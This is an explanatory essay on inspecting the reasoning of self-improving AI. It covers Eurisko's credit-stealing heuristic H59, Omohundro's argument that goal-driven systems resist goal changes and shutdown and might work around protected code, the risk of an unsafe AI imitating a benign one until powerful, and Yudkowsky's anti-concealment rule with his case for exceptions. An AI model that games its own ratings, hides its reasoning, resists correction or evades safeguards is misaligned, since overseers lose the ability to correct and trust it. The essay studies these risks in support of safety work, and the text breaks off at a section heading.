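# Transparency and Inspectability of Reasoning in Self-Improving AI Systems

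## What self-improving AI is, and what it means to inspect its reasoning

Self-improving AI is AI that helps change itself or build its successor. Some designers of such systems have asked for them to be inspectable, meaning that a competent outsider can find out what a system concluded and what led it to that conclusion. Eurisko, an early program that could rewrite parts of itself, gave its builders a practical reason to want inspectability.

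Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived the program Eurisko in 1976 and described it in *EURISKO* (1983). Eurisko made discoveries using heuristics, rules of thumb of the form "if this holds, try that". It stored every concept and heuristic in the same format, as a record with labelled entries. One entry named the record's creator, and another, called Worth, scored how useful the item had proved, from 0 to 1000. Because heuristics were themselves records, one heuristic could alter another or write a new one. At first every creator entry named Lenat. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* recounts that more and more of them named a heuristic as the program ran.

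One of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, H59, soon had nearly the highest possible Worth. Lenat's group read the rule and could not at first understand why it was rated so highly. They then monitored it as it ran and found that whenever the program recorded a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, taking credit for other rules' work. The group had trouble preventing this kind of trick because the rules could access all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard a programmer might add. They eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

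H59 was readable from the start, but to find its fault the group needed to see what the rule did over time as well as read its text. They caught another fault partly by luck. A heuristic appeared whose rule was that all machine-made heuristics were bad and should be deleted, and it happened to be among the first the program deleted.

### Self-modification, and the three places where it happens

Self-modification is a change that an AI system makes to its own code, goals, training or successor. A successor is a later version or new system that an earlier system produced or helped produce. Recursive self-improvement is self-modification in which each improved version is better at making the next improvement. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, gave this as one of the reasons AI might far surpass human level in a short time. He used "Friendly AI" to mean AI whose goals benefit people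 and continue to do so as it improves itself.

Eurisko did a good deal of self-modification and a little recursive self-improvement. The programming language Lisp has two tests for equality, a fast one and a more general one. Eurisko worked out how they were related and replaced the general test with the fast one in parts of its own code. Most of these replacements were bugs, and a few were improvements. This was self-modification, but making a program faster does not by itself make it better at improving itself. Eurisko came closer to recursive self-improvement when it loosened a heuristic by changing an "and" to an "or". It found the result useless, deleted it, and wrote several new heuristics against changes of that sort. It kept two of them, which could guide all its later rule-writing. The gains stayed small. In elementary mathematics, about 500 hours of running yielded 11 valuable new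 heuristics, none of them a powerful one for set theory or number theory. Lenat reports that whenever Eurisko modified the code that controlled its own order of work, the result was bugs.

Eurisko changed only its program code. Code is text, so a programmer can compare the old and new versions and read the differences. Most AI systems today are neural networks, which learn from examples and can be changed in two places besides their code.

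The first of these is the training recipe and its data: the examples a network learns from, how the training program scores its answers, and how long training lasts. An AI system changes the recipe or data when it writes training code for its successor, or produces and grades the examples. The recipe is mostly readable too, but its effects appear only after training. Changing one line about which answers earn a high score can change how the finished system behaves on questions nobody had in mind when writing that line.

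The other place is the network's weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what it computes. Training adjusts these weights, so a system with the necessary access could change its own by starting another round of training on itself. Comparing the old weights with the new gives a very long list of small differences, which does not by itself show what the system will now do differently. A modification that is easy to understand in the recipe can therefore be hard to interpret in the weights, and a reviewer who has approved the recipe has not yet examined the change to the weights.

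### How far AI now takes part in building AI

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, under human direction. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and its post *When AI builds itself* said in June 2026 that "We are not there yet". According to Fortune (2026), the same post put Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase at more than 80%. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) followed by September. OpenAI claims "strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These are all the companies' own statements. The newest outside check is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration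 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and found people still in control, with the models serving largely as research assistants. However, Anthropic supplied the internal data, and METR disclosed that the company then redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. On November 10 Anthropic stated in a prospectus that it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, though *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on the models it expects, not on current ones. At the end of that month its chief executive announced a 14-day wait before any new frontier model helps to improve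 future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

### The bank's lending program

A system that does not modify itself makes it easier to see what inspection adds to testing. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses a machine learning program to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues, alleging racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the program never receives an applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. A separate panel of human judges considers ten real applicants equally qualified, but the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

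The test establishes that something is wrong. Whether anyone can find the cause depends on what kind of program the bank bought.

Suppose the bank's program is a decision tree, a branching series of questions such as whether the applicant earns more than a certain sum and, if so, whether they have missed a payment in the last five years. Each answer leads to another question until a branch ends in "approve" or "refuse". Training selects the questions, and their order, that best sort the bank's past cases. An auditor can check a refusal by following the applicant's answers through the tree. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story, the auditor might discover that the program uses address information in a way that penalises people who were born in, or used to live in, predominantly poor areas. If black applicants come from such areas more often, the address acts as a proxy for race, even though the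 bank was right that the program was not given applicants' race.

If the program is a neural network, it turns the application into numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through more such layers to produce a single number, which is compared with the bank's cut-off. No single step checks the applicant's address. Any influence the address has is spread across a great many weights, which also carry the influence of income, age and everything else on the form. Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that with a complicated network, it may prove nearly impossible to understand why, or even how, the program judges applicants by race. Inspectability therefore requires more than access to a system's parts, since the auditor may have a complete copy of the weights and still face what engineers call a black box, a system known only by its inputs and outputs.

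An auditor can test a black box by submitting the same application twice with only the address changed. This works if she already suspects the address, whereas a decision tree can show her a cause she had not thought of. But a tree with many thousands of branches may let her trace any single refusal while giving her little idea of how it treats applicants in general. The authors say only that the network "may" defeat the auditor and that the tree "may" help her.

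### Inspectable, principled, predictable, explainable, verifiable

These words refer to different properties, and a system can have one while lacking others, though writers on AI often use them almost interchangeably.

"Transparent" is another word for "inspectable", defined above. A design is principled if its builders can explain why each part should give correct results, not just show that it has done so in tests. Yudkowsky's picture of perfect software includes designers who know it is reliable and can easily explain why to people who do not program. He offered this as an ideal to start from, before any trade-offs.

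AM, a program for mathematical discovery that Lenat wrote before Eurisko, used a method that could be inspected but had no principled basis. It stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp code, made a small change to the code, and examined what the new version defined. For instance, given the definition of a set of sets, it could replace "set" with "list" and arrive at a new and meaningful concept. A Lisp programmer could follow every step, but Lenat understood only afterwards why so many of the steps led to useful concepts. Common mathematical functions are very short in Lisp, so a small change to one often produces another useful one. In that light, he wrote, it looked "much more like a fluke that AM worked". His group had meanwhile tried the same method on heuristics, whose code could run to more than a page, and repeatedly got terrible results.

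A system is predictable if people can tell in advance what it will do. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, was principled but not predictable. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that a machine limited to moves its programmers would have chosen could not have beaten Kasparov. But the programmers had good grounds to expect that its moves would tend to lead to won positions. If they had also locked the code away and kept no records of its calculations, Deep Blue would still have been principled, but nobody else could have inspected it. Predictability is also valuable in its own right. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of courts, where judges follow precedent so that people can write contracts knowing how a court will treat them. A sealed lending program that has refused every applicant below a certain income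 for ten years gives borrowers the same benefit, even though they may not know why it refuses them.

A result is explainable if someone can give an account of it that the people concerned can understand, even if nobody predicted it. Eurisko designed fleets for a war game called Traveller and won national tournaments with them in 1981 and 1982. Nobody had predicted that some of its ships would carry 101 crew when they needed only 99, but the reason is easy to explain. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so the first hit left 100 people, which was still enough.

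An explanation can also be easy to follow and false. Suppose the bank has a second program write to each rejected applicant, giving whichever reason sounds most plausible for someone of that income and age. The letters are clear, but they may have nothing to do with what the network computed. An explanation is called faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. A faithful explanation can still be hard to follow. If a credit formula adds up four thousand weighted items, an auditor can list what each one contributed, but the list won't give the applicant an explanation she can use.

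Finally, a system is verifiable if someone can check whether it meets a stated requirement. The strictest check is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets a precisely written specification. Suppose the bank adds a line of code that blocks every loan above half a million dollars, whatever its neural network computes. An auditor can use that line to prove that no larger loan will get through, but she learns nothing about why the network refuses anyone. She can read all of the decision tree, but she cannot verify that it is fair until somebody specifies exactly what fairness requires.

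Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect that verifying AI that acts across many fields will depend on inspection. Nobody could check such a system's behavior in every situation, so its builders would have to verify what it is trying to do. Inspecting the design might confirm that the system is searching for solutions people would call ethical, but the builders still would not know which solution it will find.

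### Inspection from outside and from within

A self-improving system, like a person inspecting it, needs access to its workings, because it cannot deliberately improve a part without some record of what the part does. Eurisko depended on such access. In the early attempts, each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code, an "if" and a "then", and the program produced almost nothing useful when it combined or changed them. Over six years, Lenat's group divided these blocks into many small entries, each labeled with the kind of test or action it held. The average length of an entry fell from 60 lines to 3, and the program began to produce valuable heuristics.

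The same arrangement also helped users, who could interrupt Eurisko and ask what the current function was for, how long it usually took and why the program had called it. But a format that works well for a program may not be one that people can understand. For example, a program can retrain a neural network repeatedly, keeping whichever version scores best, without ever needing a description of the network that a person could follow.

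A system inspecting itself can miss faults that outsiders catch. Eurisko repeatedly used its records of running times to find one kind of mistake. Each heuristic had a quick test for whether it might be relevant and a slower test for whether it was. When a new heuristic's quick test took longer than its slow one, the program could detect and correct this on its own, because its designers had told it what to look for. The program did not catch H59, a heuristic that altered the records of credit it used to rate its heuristics. By those records, H59 was among its best rules. Lenat's group could see the fault because they did not depend on the ratings. They then introduced protected code, which limited what the program could change in itself but not what people could read.

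## Why self-modification strengthens the case for inspection

Lenat's group found the rule H59 only after it had spoiled Eurisko's records, and the delay did them little harm. Eurisko was far less capable than its programmers, who could stop it, study the rule and rewrite the program. Several writers have argued that people may not get a second chance with a more capable system that changes itself. If they are right, people need to see the reasoning behind a change before it takes effect.

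No single work sets out this argument in full. The following is a reconstruction, and its premises come from writings of 2001 to 2010.

1. A fault in one version of a system can pass to its successors. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro raised the worry when Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, asked whether systems would behave as intended "even after many generations of self-improvement". According to Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an AI may have to make a million changes to its code, one after another, without a single catastrophic one.
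2. Tests of behavior cannot cover the situations that a more capable successor will meet. Yudkowsky argues this in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), and so do Bostrom and Yudkowsky.
3. A system whose goals have gone wrong may have reason to hide it and to resist correction. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gives the argument for resistance, and Yudkowsky and colleagues add the hiding.
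4. Correction is easier early, while people are still more capable than the system. This appears in the same chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic and, in a sharper form, in the 2001 book by Yudkowsky.

Therefore people should be able to see the reasoning behind a change before it takes effect.

Most of these works argued from these premises that builders must get a system's goals right from the start. The 2001 book came closest to the conclusion above because it also proposed that the AI itself should aim to be transparent.

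### How faults add up over many changes

After most failed actions, an agent can update its picture of the world and try another tactic, as Yudkowsky and colleagues point out. A change to the agent itself is riskier, because a bad one may damage the part that would notice the failure. Omohundro (2009) says in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, that a system that improves its own learning performs better forever after, but one that slightly alters its goals by mistake may behave badly from then on, by its earlier standard.

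Suppose each change a system makes to itself has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a fault that stays in every later version. The probability that 1,000 changes in a row introduce no such fault is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The system therefore has about a 63% chance of containing at least one lasting fault after 1,000 changes, even though each change is 99.9% reliable.

If an inspection catches 99% of faults before they take effect, the chance that a change leaves a lasting fault falls to 1 in 100,000, and the chance that all 1,000 changes go well rises to 0.99999^1000, or about 99%. The fault rate and the catch rate are illustrative assumptions. The table gives results for other catch rates and for the million changes that Yudkowsky and colleagues have in mind.

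| Share of faults the inspection catches | Chance that 1,000 changes all go well | Chance that 1,000,000 changes all go well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | practically zero |
| 90% | 90% | practically zero |
| 99% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.999% | 99% |

An inspection good enough for 1,000 changes is nearly useless for a million. Over that many, it could miss only one fault in 100,000.

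The 37% figure depends on the assumption that faults are independent, which is probably false. The same tools and habits of reasoning produce each change, so faults are likely to occur together. For example, there could be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system's method of changing itself is unsound, which would make every change faulty, and no other source of faults. The average would still be one fault per 1,000 changes, but all 1,000 changes would go well 99.9% of the time and all would go badly the rest of the time. At the other extreme, exactly one change in every 1,000 is faulty, so the whole series never goes well. The chance that all 1,000 changes go well could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 99.9% with the same average rate, so the 37% should not be read as a forecast.

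When many faults have one cause, an inspector who catches the first has reason to look for the rest. But an inspection that catches 99% of faults on average may miss one kind every time. If the system produces only that kind, the inspection adds nothing and the figure drops back to 37%. This could easily happen if the inspector is a copy of the system that wrote the change, since the two would share blind spots.

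The chance that a change introduces a lasting fault may also drift as the system improves. Suppose it starts at 1 in 1,000. If each version is a little more careful than the last, and the chance falls by 1% of its current value with every change, the probability that 1,000 changes all go well is about 90%, and it is almost the same for a million. If each version is instead more complicated than the last, and the chance rises by 0.1% of its current value with every change, the probability for 1,000 changes is about 18%.

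Some people expect later versions of a self-improving AI to improve on earlier ones and repair their faults. Yudkowsky gave good grounds for this in 2001. He argued that if programmers write special code to make a young AI believe the sky is green, the AI will eventually notice the anomaly and correct it. If they replace a fast sorting procedure with a slow one, the AI will switch back once it notices. In a later chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, he imagines programmers building an AI before Copernicus. Their AI need not believe forever that the Sun orbits the Earth, provided they understood inference better than astronomy.

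In all three examples the system can recognize the fault by its own standards. A slow procedure serves almost any goal worse, and a false belief about the sky conflicts with what the system observes, but no observation conflicts with a mistaken goal. The chapter describes programmers who are sure that some political system will make people happy and program the AI to bring it about. Because they give the AI no way to reconsider that decision when the results come in, learning more about the world does not help. Yudkowsky made a similar exception in 2001 for errors that affect how a system decides to modify its own goals, which he called a genuine route to catastrophic failure. Eurisko's H59, which corrupted the program's own ratings, is another fault of this kind.

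The repair objection thus removes many ordinary errors from the first premise, but not faults in a system's goals or in whatever the system uses to judge its own changes.

### What tests of a weaker version leave out

A system that fails in one of every 1,000 situations would pass 3,000 randomly chosen tests in a row only about 5% of the time, so 3,000 straight passes are strong evidence that a system fails less often than that. But this holds only if the tests resemble the situations the system will meet later.

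Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic illustrates the problem with a story about US Army researchers who wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set, and tested it on the rest. The network classified every test photograph correctly, but when the Pentagon tried it on other photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to tell cloudy from sunny. Yudkowsky warns that the story may be apocryphal, as he could find no first-hand report. It still shows that a perfect test score can rule out luck without ruling out a wrong rule that happens to fit both the training and test photographs.

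Self-modification makes this worse because it changes what the system can do. The chapter discusses Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal that machines learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then have that happiness as their basic value. Suppose such a machine has learned a rule that also counts a tiny picture of a smiling face as happiness. While the machine is weak, it can get more smiles only by pleasing people, so it passes every test. A far more capable successor with the same rule might be able to manufacture enormous numbers of tiny smiling faces. Tests of the weaker machine could not include this action, because only the stronger one could take it.

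Even an ordinary machine can meet situations its designer did not plan for. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that a toaster, designed with bread in mind, may set fire to a cloth that somebody puts in it. A toaster's designer can still list most of what might go into it, but the designer of a system that will work in many fields and have abilities its present version lacks cannot make such a list.

Hibbard replied that the tank story does not apply to reinforcement learning in general, where systems learn from rewards. In his design, people's expressions of agreement continue to train the machine's concept of happiness, so if the machine started counting pictures as happiness, people would disagree and it would learn from the correction. This reply is fair as long as people notice the mistake and the machine does not manipulate their agreement. Yudkowsky warns that a sufficiently powerful AI that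 aims to satisfy its programmers might alter their brains so that they are satisfied.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler makes a broader objection in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which rejects the picture of one opaque agent that rewrites itself. He expects "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of AI systems that each perform a task, such as developing new services. In his account, improvement happens across the whole process of research and development, as some systems propose designs, others test them, and others gather feedback from users. The systems that people use do not contain the machinery for building AI and do not change after release, so developers can test them at length beforehand. Drexler's example is a translation system, which takes in a text, outputs a translation and stops. Wide knowledge of history or chemistry would improve its translations without giving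 it any other task.

If successors look like this, tests can cover much more of what they will meet. A research process also lets people examine more than the finished system, such as the data, the training methods and the results of earlier versions. The AI companies now use models to write code for research that people direct, which is closer to Drexler's picture than to a program rewriting itself alone. However, only people with access to such a process can see it, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment illustrate.

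Faults can also spread through the process Drexler describes. He holds that basic research on algorithms and training methods could be fast and safe with relatively little human guidance, and he reserves strong guidance for applications. But a fault in a training method can enter every application that developers build with it. His proposal gives people more places to look for an inherited fault, though they would need to inspect the basic research as well as the products.

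### Why a system might protect the wrong goal

Omohundro's argument covers any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal and whatever kind of program pursues it. He describes the goal with a utility function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. His example in the talk is a chess-playing robot that values only the games of chess it wins. Suppose its owners propose to reprogram it to value checkers instead. The robot compares how many chess games it expects to win in each case, say 1,000 if it keeps playing chess and none if it plays checkers.

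The robot makes this comparison with its present utility function, which counts only chess, so the first future scores 1,000 and the second scores 0. The reprogrammed robot would rate the second future highly, but its rating does not enter into the decision. In general, if U is the system's present utility function, the system accepts a change of goals only when

expected U with the change > expected U without it.

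If a system can foresee the effects of a change and scores them by its current goal, U, it will usually reject a change that replaces U with something else. It will also reject being switched off, since a robot can't win games while it is off. This holds even if the system doesn't fear death or resent its owners.

Omohundro doubts that protected code like Eurisko's would hold back a much more capable system, which would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. It might build a separate agent to run the forbidden version, or write a new layer of software on top of the protected code and modify that layer.

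This tendency protects good goals as well as bad ones. Yudkowsky and colleagues compare it to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would likely refuse it because he does not currently want people to die. They conclude that most utility functions should survive self-modification, as long as the AI can correctly predict the effects of its changes. A mistaken goal would survive for the same reason. They add that an unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one until it became powerful, because people who recognized the danger would destroy it before it could achieve its goals. Such concealment would defeat behavioral tests and could weaken other inspections. In the earlier calculation, if an inspection that catches 99% of ordinary mistakes catches only half of concealed faults, and every fault is concealed, the chance that all 1,000 changes go well is 61%.

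Omohundro allows three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by valuing the time during which the stored function is zero. A system short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. And a system in a conflict might gain by adopting a preference for revenge, even when revenge would harm the system itself, and showing that preference to its opponent, which would then leave it alone. He considers the first two unlikely in practice.

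The main objection is that a capable system need not have the sort of goal that the argument requires. The chess robot's goal is to keep winning games without limit, whereas Drexler's translation system finishes its task when it has translated the page. It gains nothing by existing after that, so it has no reason to resist being switched off or replaced. Drexler argues that this holds however intelligent the system is, because intelligence and goals can vary independently. Yudkowsky had similarly argued in 2001 that once a system has achieved a goal that nothing can later undo, its continued existence has no further value to it. He also thought that a well-designed AI would try to keep its goals valid and would let their present content change.

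Omohundro argues that capable systems will come to resemble the chess robot. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, spending money and gaining nothing. A theorem in economics shows that an agent can avoid this kind of loss only by acting as if it maximized some utility function, and a self-improving system would have reason to remove all such weaknesses from itself. Drexler replies that even trivial agents can satisfy the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires consistent preferences, and the translation system can have consistent preferences about the page in front of it without having any about next year.

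I think we should therefore read the premise as a claim about some systems only.

Omohundro claims little more than this when he calls his drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Drexler accepts that people will want AI that plans and acts in the world, and that long-term goals may lead some of these agents to protect themselves. A builder would then need to know which sort of system she has. She could not learn this from good behavior in tests, because a system with a limited task and a system imitating one could pass the same tests.

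### How long correction stays easy

Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic divides the growth of an AI into two stages. During development, the programmers are more intelligent and more cunning than the AI, and they can change its code without its consent. Once the AI is more intelligent than they are, they must rely on the goal system they already gave it. If that goal system is wrong, the AI may resist their attempts to fix it, and would probably win. Yudkowsky's 2001 book says more bluntly, "You cannot coerce a self-modifying AI."

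How much this matters depends on how quickly the first stage ends. Yudkowsky and colleagues think it could end suddenly. If software is holding AI back, then by the time someone writes the right program, there may be enough hardware to run many fast copies of it. They concede that the rate is hard to estimate and that returns may diminish as an AI uses up the easiest improvements.

In a series of blog posts in late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson disputed the idea of a sudden takeover. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the replies. Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to improve them in secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asks what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

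Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team on that plan for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thinks the team fell short because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also lists conditions that keep competitors close together, including information leaks, shared standards, and firms' need for one another's products.

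If AI develops this way, a faulty system will be one of many with similar ability. Its makers and their competitors could still correct it late, and the early stage would matter less.

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of conditions and added others, the most important being how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this speed, and the way early wins help produce later ones, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools helped people without changing their brains, whereas a self-improving AI would improve the system that makes the improvements. He also expected AI projects with different values to share less with one another than Engelbart shared with his fellow scientists.

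The history of computer tools could not settle this, because the two sides disagreed about whether an AI would be like those tools. Progress so far looks gradual, but the evidence comes from systems that mostly assist researchers, and Yudkowsky's prediction was about systems that no longer need them.

Spreading improvement over many parties can also spread faults. Leaks and shared standards keep competitors level because they let firms copy what works. If a successful design contains a fault that tests do not reveal, firms will copy the fault as well. Several competitors would then have the same fault, and none would be well placed to notice it in the others. Hanson's picture gives people longer to find a fault, but the extra time helps only if they inspect the systems for one.

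### What follows if the premises hold

If all four premises are true of a system, its makers cannot rely on behavioral tests, because the tests leave out situations that its successors will meet and because the system might behave well only until it no longer has to. They also cannot count on fixing problems afterwards, so they need further evidence about a change before it takes effect.

Reading the system's reasoning is one way to get such evidence. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggest that inspecting Deep Blue might reveal that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. The corresponding question for a system that modifies itself is whether the new version still searches for what the old one was meant to find.

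The argument supports some check besides behavioral tests but leaves open which kind would work. A mathematical proof that a change preserves the system's goals would serve without requiring people to read the reasoning. Engineers already use proofs for computer chips, which they cannot patch after manufacture. Drexler suggests that people could leave the inner workings of each component opaque and control what surrounds it: how developers built it, how much computing power it has, which other systems it can communicate with, and whether anything can alter it. An auditor could check all of that without knowing how the component reaches its answers.

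## Openness as a goal of the AI itself: the proposals of 2001

Drexler's controls would surround an AI component, much as protected code surrounded Eurisko's rules. In his 2001 book, Yudkowsky wanted the AI itself to help keep its reasoning open to people. He proposed a rule that the AI never hide what it does or thinks from its programmers. He also proposed a "flight recorder" that would let people reconstruct any past state of the AI, including one in which it had decided to hide something.

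The book describes a design for a "seed AI", the term used around 2000 for an AI that can understand and rewrite itself. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that hoped to build such a system and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the book. Nobody had a seed AI to experiment on, so both proposals rest on argument alone.

### The rule and the cycle behind it

The rule reads: "Never try to conceal your actions or cognitive state from your human programmers." It belongs to the AI's goal system, the part of the design that represents what the AI aims at and ranks actions by it. Yudkowsky calls the AI's final aims supergoals and the means to them subgoals. Openness is only a subgoal. The AI places no value on it for its own sake, but it wants to be Friendly, and concealment would interrupt a process that makes it Friendlier:

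1. Events inside the AI produce something that the programmers can observe, such as text on a monitor.
2. The programmers use this to form a picture of the AI, including its current idea of what Friendliness is.
3. They compare that idea with their own, better one.
4. They work out a change that should bring the AI's idea closer to theirs, and they make it.
5. The change has the effect they predicted, and the AI acts in a Friendlier way.

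Suppose a young AI that is trying to benefit people comes to think they are better off never hearing bad news. If its programmers can see this thought, they can correct it, and the AI will then benefit people more. If the AI hides the thought, the mistake remains. Yudkowsky says that such an AI would see concealment as working against its own goal.

For this to work, the AI must accept that its idea of Friendliness could be wrong. Omohundro's chess robot scores every proposed change by its present goal, so it has no reason to accept a correction to that goal. Yudkowsky wanted the AI's supergoals to be probabilistic. The AI would treat the goals its programmers wrote as evidence of what the programmers think Friendliness is, and it would expect to get better evidence later.

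The cycle also depends on the programmers. In Yudkowsky's version of the steps, they form a "(correct)" model of the AI and compare it with their "(superior)" model of Friendliness. If either description is false, the cycle can make the AI worse. He thought both would usually be true at the start, because a young AI would have very little common sense. A more mature AI could later repair the programmers' mistakes, as long as none was irreversible.

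The rule does not require the AI to agree with its programmers. If it thinks they are about to permanently damage its goals, it can tell them so, and Yudkowsky says someone had better talk it over with the AI in case the AI is right.

### What the AI has to understand

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to understand this rule well enough to have invented it, although an AI can obey a rule without knowing the reason for it. To understand the rule that well, the AI would need to know a good deal about other minds and about itself.

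| To do this | The AI must be able to represent |
|---|---|
| Follow the rule | The programmers, what they believe, and what they believe about the AI; how the data they see leads them to those beliefs; which of its own plans would leave them with a false or incomplete picture |
| See the reason for the rule | Friendliness as something separate from its present goals; the programmers' greater competence in it; each step by which they find and correct a fault |
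| Help build safeguards | A future version of itself that has gone wrong, perhaps because of something it already believes; that version's motive for hiding; the possibility that the programmers are the ones in error; the ways the future version might defeat a safeguard |

Yudkowsky admitted that even a basic version of this would take programmers considerable effort, but he expected the AI to apply the rule to cases that nobody had listed. For example, it would recognize that it should not disable the interface programmers use to make changes, or present data in a format that leads them to misread it. If someone deleted the rule from its memory, it could work the rule out again from what it knew about itself and its programmers.

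### Why he did not rely on a ban

Yudkowsky thought that code written to detect and block attempts at concealment would fail for two reasons, although it would be much simpler to write than a goal of openness. First, such code recognizes only the forms of concealment that its programmer thought of, and it does not improve as the AI does. Second, an AI that can rewrite itself will examine the ban as it examines any other part of its code. He argued that such an AI can infer from a line of code only that a programmer once thought the line was a good idea. Writing a craving for ice cream into the AI's code would therefore work only if typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream" at the console would work too.

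He concluded that a safeguard needs the AI's consent, and he expected a Friendly AI to give it. If programmers asked the AI to assess a new, untested AI, it would probably recommend safeguards. An AI with no bias in its own favor should reach the same conclusion about itself when it reads its own source code. It should even accept a safeguard that slightly hampers a sound AI but greatly hampers one that has gone wrong.

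But the argument about code also applies to the AI's goals, since programmers wrote those too. Yudkowsky accepted this. He said that the goal system has to survive its own judgment, and granted that this may be somewhat circular. The rule against concealment would last only as long as the reasons for it remained true and the AI could see that they were. A ban that the AI could not remove would avoid this weakness, but he assumed that no such ban was possible for a self-modifying system.

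### When the AI thinks it has a good reason to hide

Yudkowsky allowed that concealment can be right. If a programmer badly misunderstood a Friendly AI and was about to make a harmful change that the AI could not talk her out of, the AI would do some good by hiding. But an AI whose goals had gone wrong could have an argument for hiding with exactly the same structure, and it could not tell which case it was in by going over the argument again.

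He compares this with people who decide that the end justifies the means. Many people in history have done so, and often the promised benefit did not follow. People who conclude that they are a special case who can safely reason this way also have a poor record, so a person's conviction that she is justified is weak evidence that she is.

So Yudkowsky has the present AI think about a future version of itself, knowing only that this version judges concealment to be justified. The present AI then asks whether that version is more likely to have gone wrong or to be right. It can answer using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, once it has three numbers. Yudkowsky supplied none, so the numbers below are invented.

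Suppose that 1% of future versions have gone wrong, and that half of those judge concealment justified. Suppose that 0.1% of sound versions do too. Then

P(gone wrong, given that it judges concealment justified) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%.

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 future versions have gone wrong, and that 500 of those want to hide something. Suppose also that 99 of the 99,000 sound versions want to hide something. Then 500 of the 599 versions that want to hide something have gone wrong. So a version that finds a good reason to hide something has probably gone wrong, even though almost all versions are sound.

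If 5% of sound versions judge concealment justified and the other numbers stay the same, 4,950 sound versions and 500 that have gone wrong want to hide something. The probability that a version wanting to hide something has gone wrong then falls to about 9%. The two groups are equal in size when about 0.5% of sound versions want to hide something. The argument from probability therefore holds only while sound versions very rarely find a reason for concealment. It is of little use for an AI that often has legitimate secrets, such as one that handles medical records and must keep them from its own programmers.

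The rule could still be worth keeping at 9%, because the two mistakes may not be equally bad. At that figure there are about ten sound versions for every one that has gone wrong, so a rule against all concealment does more good than harm if a failed version's secrecy is more than about ten times as damaging as a sound version's openness. Yudkowsky also relied on this imbalance, saying that mistaken concealment would do far more harm than justified concealment would do good. He added that any programmer who discovered a violation would become extremely suspicious of the AI. The calculation also understates the case for the rule, because it assumes that sound versions are right whenever they want to hide something.

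The case for the rule weakens as the AI improves, because a more capable AI would find real reasons for concealment more often and might go wrong less often. Yudkowsky could easily imagine wanting an AI far beyond human intelligence to hide some of its actions from him, so he did not mean the rule to last forever. But then someone has to decide when it ends. If a young AI decides that it is intelligent enough to ignore the rule, that decision is a sign that something has gone wrong.

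He suggested, with some hesitation, that the rule could include an exception letting the AI ignore it once its intelligence was well above the human level. He thought this was probably safe because an AI, unlike a person, would not be tempted to overestimate itself when the rule became inconvenient. Nobody had built such an AI, so this was an assumption. The exception also depends on the AI's estimate of its own intelligence, at the stage when people would find that estimate hardest to check.

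### If the AI has stopped caring about the rule

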